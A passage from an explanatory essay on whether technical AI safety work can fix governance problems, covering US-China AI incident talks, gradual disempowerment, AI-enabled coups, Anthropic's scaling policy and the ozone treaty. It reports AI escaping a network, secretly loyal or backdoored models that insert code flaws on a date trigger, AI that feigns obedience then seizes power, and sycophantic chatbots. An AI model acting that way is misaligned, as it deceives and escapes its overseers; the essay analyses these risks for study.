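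A standard for reporting AI incidents does much better on all four risks. It would have to define an incident, set how serious one must be before a country reports it, and list what to report and to whom. Writing it requires no access to anyone's models. It would also fill a gap in the existing public databases, which rely on news articles and so miss incidents that companies or governments keep quiet.

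Individual reports are riskier than the standard. A report that explained exactly how a model had escaped from a company's network could expose a flaw in the network and help others repeat the escape. An urgent alert could leave this out and give only the time of the incident, the kinds of systems affected, whether the model was still running and whom to call. A government might also send a false or misleading alert, so the other side would need a way to check it.

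### Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), talks planned for September 2026 would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

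ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that before a September summit in Washington, the United States proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. On 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

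The channel resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it fits the advice of RAND and of Bucknall and colleagues to start with less technical subjects. But in mid-November, much about the channel was still undecided or secret. Public statements had not explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a shared threshold for alerts, one government might treat an event as a national emergency while the other thought it too minor to mention.

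US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest form of technical cooperation.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that the two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

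The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But he described only a political principle and did not define human involvement. A shared technical standard could specify how much time and information a person needs before approving an attack.

Mistrust limits how far US-China talks on AI can go. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft have made cooperation harder, though experts see room for it on cybersecurity and crisis management. Former American officials have defended the talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may win support in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

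### Contact between scientists

American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI safety more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans, and that it has kept that position. These papers are the clearest examples of shared technical work between the two countries. They are a small part of the field, because most American research on AI safety has no foreign co-author. The complete figures stop at 2022, before some of the sharpest disputes over AI chips.

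The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, have mainly produced joint statements. Participants at a 2024 meeting in Venice identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. Such statements can show governments where scientists agree, but someone still has to build and test the verification tools.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* falls between a statement and new research because it reviewed existing evidence. Britain led the project, and 30 countries contributed, including the United States and China. The interim version appeared in May 2024. The report gave the American and Chinese governments a common account of the risks without requiring them to share a model or run an experiment.

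The clearest examples of joint testing involve allies. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. An international network of such institutes, whose founding members did not include China, also ran a trial with testing software from Britain and Singapore. Allies can give each other access to models and test results that they would hesitate to show a rival.

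Official contact between rivals can easily lapse, as it has in nuclear security. China and the United States opened a joint training and research centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reported that strategic competition had since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If Ding is right about trust, keeping even these unofficial meetings going could make it easier for the two governments to share more complex technology later.

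## Why some researchers doubt that technical work can fix institutions

Some researchers doubt that technical work can fix institutions, because a tool can make an AI system safer, or a treaty easier to check, and still leave companies and governments with the same reasons to act recklessly. Similarly, permissive action links could stop a rogue officer from firing a nuclear weapon, but they did nothing about the rivalry that led the superpowers to build tens of thousands of these weapons.

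### Failure with no single culprit

Critch, who had argued in 2020 that research can make rules feasible, turned to this problem the next year in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one of its stories, AI tools that advise managers become good enough to replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and eventually run mines, factories and building sites without people. Their goods are so cheap that regulators struggle to show any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, water and oxygen, nobody can stop them.

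In Critch's second version of the story, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, regulators demand fuller reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and the strict countries give way. Both end the same way as the first because competition rewards whoever automates faster. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person.

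Better tools might only slow such a process. Suppose half of an economy consists of human-run companies, which grow by 5% a year, and the other half consists of automated companies, which grow by 10%. After 50 years, the human-run companies make up about 9% of the economy. If researchers build tools that raise the human-run companies' growth to 7.5%, those companies make up 24% instead. That is a big improvement, but their share is still shrinking. A tax that closed the gap in growth would keep their share at half, as long as automated companies could not move to a country without the tax.

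One reply is that an automated company with aligned AI could compete just as hard and then spend its profits as its shareholders wished. If the company threatened the oxygen supply, they would presumably tell it to stop, since they need oxygen too. This reply addresses the part of Critch's story in which companies pursue goals that nobody chose or understands. It is weaker against ordinary pollution, where each company's owners keep the profit and everybody shares the damage. Those owners would need a law or an agreement. Aligned AI might help them negotiate one, but they would still be tempted to stay out of it.

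### Institutions that no longer need people

Critch's stories mix competition with misaligned AI, which makes it hard to tell how much harm competition would do alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that remains even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

They start from the observation that governments and markets serve people for two reasons. People vote and choose what to buy, and governments and companies also need their work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse an order. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker:

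1. Companies replace workers because their competitors are doing so.
2. People lose income and can no longer threaten to strike. The government collects more of its tax from AI profits and less from wages.
3. The government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.
4. Companies spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying for rules that help them automate further, while automated police make protest less effective.

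A remedy for one problem can make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the government for money and it no longer needs their taxes.

The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which funds itself from oil or similar revenue and so needs little from its taxpayers. Such states are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that institutions can survive when a state stops depending on its taxpayers, provided those institutions are strong enough beforehand.

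In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance. The feedback loops in these accounts only make things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but they answer that each institution is under pressure from the others, and that a government with advanced AI could break up a protest movement before it grew. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while employers and governments still need them.

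Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break could happen before the AI exists, and it would be a severe case of global turbulence.

Kulveit and colleagues support some technical research. They want ways to measure how much influence people are losing, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. But they regard legal limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. Measurements could at least give governments timely warning, but this would help only if governments act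 on warnings better than they have acted on forecasts.

### AI that obeys the wrong person

Kulveit and colleagues worry that power will drift away from people in general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worry that a few people will take it. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of others to go along. AI that surpassed human experts could remove this obstacle in several ways:

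- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until an army bought one of them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

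Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the number of human-level workers the company could run would be between:

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million, and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. But even a million workers who never refuse an order would be a large staff for a conspiracy.

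Alignment research does not remove the danger of an AI-assisted coup and could increase it. Few people would attempt a coup with AI that was obviously unreliable. If developers learn to make AI do exactly what they want, a would-be dictator can use it with confidence. Someone might also attempt a coup because their AI seemed obedient when it was not, and that AI might later take power itself.

Technical safeguards can help, though. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse requests to assist with a coup or insert hidden loyalties. They also recommend that auditors examine models, training data and training code, and that security measures hold even against a company's own senior executives. Finding a hidden loyalty may be difficult. In 2024, Anthropic researchers and others trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told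 it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Armies could also buy AI from several independent suppliers. If each of three suppliers provided a third of an army's drones, a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would give a plotter only a third of them. A third might still be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. To stop the coup, the other drones would have to be able to intervene, and somebody would need the authority to order them to.

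The hardest problem is that the people these safeguards are meant to restrain are also the best placed to remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argue that no leader could remove all of them alone, because suppliers or legislators would control some. They also think that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Leaders who do not yet know who will control the strongest AI have a reason to agree to safeguards now, because a rival might otherwise use that AI against them.

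### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also abandon a safeguard without anyone conspiring to remove it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, tied the company's precautions to what its models could do. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a new version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

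Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the policy update would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular risk reports, with outside review, and makes recommendations for the whole industry.

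In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Zvi also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Critics could add that Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

This case supports the objection about incentives, because Anthropic gave up a promise to accept a burden that its rivals did not share. Technical work could still have helped. Cheaper protections would have made Anthropic less likely to have to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. Good verification would allow it to promise to pause if competitors also pause, like the commitment in the racing game discussed earlier. Anthropic's stated reason suggests that it might make such a promise, though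 its critics have grounds to want more than its word.

The old policy also had effects that outlasted it. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. A company had shown that it could define levels of capability and attach precautions to them, which made it easier for legislators to require something similar. Critch expected research to help make rules legitimate in roughly this way, although the company has since dropped the most demanding part of its policy.

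### Waiting for a fix

Some rules don't need new technology. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, points out that technical solutions may not arrive in time, and that in some cases "a governance solution is available when a technical one is not." For example, most companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but a terrorist can go to a company that doesn't. A worldwide legal requirement would close much of this gap using methods that most of the industry already has.

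Rules can do some good even without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Trager argues that it was still useful, partly because scientists cannot admit to working on such weapons. But governments accepted weak monitoring because some major powers thought other weapons were more effective. They are unlikely to accept such weak monitoring of military AI, which they expect to be very useful.

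Trager does not go so far as to claim that hope for a technical fix causes delay, and the evidence in the article suggests a different cause. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for eight years, and in December 2021 they could agree on little more than ten further days of talks. They disagreed about whether to have rules at all, and the more powerful countries did not want to give up a promising weapon.

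Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that governments tend to act too weakly at first and then too late. When a technology is new, nobody is sure who will gain from it and a few countries control most of it, so governments agree only on declarations and guidelines. By the time these problems ease, industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is harder.

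Weak early rules add to the difficulty because governments usually build on them instead of starting again. A voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord could therefore limit later rules. Rabitz's theory gives technical researchers a reason to work on measurement early, since better information could make stronger rules possible before the existing rules become too hard to change. It also gives governments a reason not to wait for that research to finish.

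### Who decides what is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) go further than Trager and accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of using the language of safety to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

In traditional safety engineering, a system is safe enough if its risks fall below a limit that society has accepted. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept.

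Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) without specifying the use or what counts as safe enough. They say developers then cite a race with China, or the risk of human extinction, as a reason to adopt AI quickly. In their view, this lets companies with an interest in selling AI decide how dangerous it is allowed to be.

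This is a serious criticism of how people use safety research, but it is harder to show that the language changed what armies did. A military that wanted AI for its speed might have bought it anyway. Khlaaf and Myers West want more technical work of the older kind, with tests for a specific use and a limit that the public has had a say in. If a targeting system wrongly identifies one person in ten, as Lavender reportedly did, better engineering can measure that rate and perhaps lower it, but someone outside the company and the army still has to decide what rate would be unacceptable.

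### Did rules or substitutes come first for the ozone layer?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful test of this dispute because both sides can cite it as support. The treaty limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

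| Year | Substitutes | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Other gases and simple pumps can already replace CFCs in most spray cans | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| About 1980 | DuPont, the largest CFC maker, largely stops looking for other substitutes | The threat of further US rules fades |
| 1986 | DuPont says it could have substitutes in about five years if there were a market for them | DuPont backs international limits, and treaty talks begin in December |
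| 1987 | Most other uses still have no substitute on the market | Governments agree to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| 1988 | AT&T and a small company, Petroferm, announce a cleaning solvent made from citrus fruit | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs |
| 1990–1992 | Factories begin producing a new coolant for refrigerators | Governments agree to end production, by 1996 in rich countries |

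On one reading, substitutes made the agreement possible. The United States first banned CFCs in the product where they were easiest to replace. DuPont supported a treaty once it believed it could sell substitutes. Governments at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, and decided to end production after engineers showed that substitutes worked. They also exempted some essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, until alternatives were ready.

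On the other reading, the prospect of regulation led companies to develop the substitutes. DuPont's chemists had identified promising replacements in the 1970s, but these would cost more than CFCs, so the company had little reason to develop them when nobody had to switch. It cut back its research when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. The citrus solvent appeared about four months after governments signed the treaty, although electronics companies had considered CFCs very hard to replace. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later argued that the treaty drove the search for alternatives by making a fall in CFC sales certain.

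For spray cans, the first reading fits better. For refrigerators and electronics, the timing favours the second, though companies could respond quickly only because earlier research had identified likely substitutes. After 1987, technical work and regulation reinforced each other. Panels of experts, many from industry, told governments which uses could switch to substitutes, and governments tightened the limits.

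The two readings suggest different policies for AI. If substitutes come first, governments should fund research on safety and verification now and write strict rules when the methods are ready. If rules come first, research without a deadline may produce methods that nobody finishes, and a government would do better to announce a firm date before it knows exactly how companies will comply. DuPont's decision to drop its research suggests that good ideas may not reach the market without help.

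AI is a harder case than CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so no country gave up much by switching. A country that limits its most powerful AI may give up an advantage over its rivals, and no harmless substitute is available. The CFC treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. These measures changed countries' incentives in a way that new coolants alone could not. Many of the substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to limit those too.

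### Enough, necessary or a distraction

Hardly anyone prominent argues that technical work is enough, but the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wrote in a 2025 forum post that much of the AI safety community behaves as if it were. He thinks alignment would be enough only if the people controlling AI were reliably responsible and no catastrophe arose from the way AI systems affect society as a whole. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which already does what its users want and could still be used to destroy cities for political reasons.

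The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that almost every alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance and competition. He asked Casper to name someone who thought otherwise, and Casper declined to single anyone out. Another commenter came closest to defending the idea, arguing that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems, so AI far more capable than people would make today's worries about institutions obsolete. But even this commenter did not think the transition to such AI was a purely technical problem. The argument also holds only if whoever controls the AI wants the coordination problems solved, which the work on coups gives reason to doubt.

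The most common view seems to be that technical work is necessary but not enough, as Byrnes holds. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Critch describes changing AI systems and reducing competitive pressure as complementary and "arguably necessary". Trager wants international bodies whose rules develop together with technical responses. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed the research programme, also said that technical fixes had limits.

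Byrnes explains the division of labour with an example from biology. Better containment is still worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate containment. One group can make it cheaper and easier to use, a second can campaign for laboratories to adopt it, and a third can argue that some of the experiments should not happen.

Casper comes closest to calling technical work a distraction, but he is referring only to research on making superhuman AI obey its creators. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said he would probably stop this research if he could do so at the press of a button. He thinks companies use it to justify moving fast. He also fears risk compensation, in which people take more risks because safety has improved. He explains this through Jevons paradox, a 19th-century economist's observation that more efficient steam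 engines could increase total coal use by making coal power cheaper. In Gan's race model, this kind of response cancelled only about a quarter to a third of the benefit of better safety research, though other models allow it to cancel all of the benefit.

Casper and Byrnes disagree most about how hard alignment will be. Casper thinks existing methods are more likely than not good enough. He points to incidents in 2025 and early 2026, when ChatGPT flattered users to a harmful degree and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and produced fake nude images of real people. He says researchers knew how to prevent all of these by the end of 2023, and that they happened because companies did not use what was known. Byrnes expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. If Byrnes is right, the incidents are weak evidence about the most dangerous systems, because even a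 careful company would not know how to make those safe.

Neither view rules out the other research that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. A tool that detects intruders or checks compliance with a treaty does not make a superhuman AI more obedient. Casper still spends about half his time on technical work, mainly on safeguards that keep working after someone retrains an open-weight model to cause harm. He told Shapira that if those safeguards became strong enough in the next few years, he might leave technical research to work only on governance.
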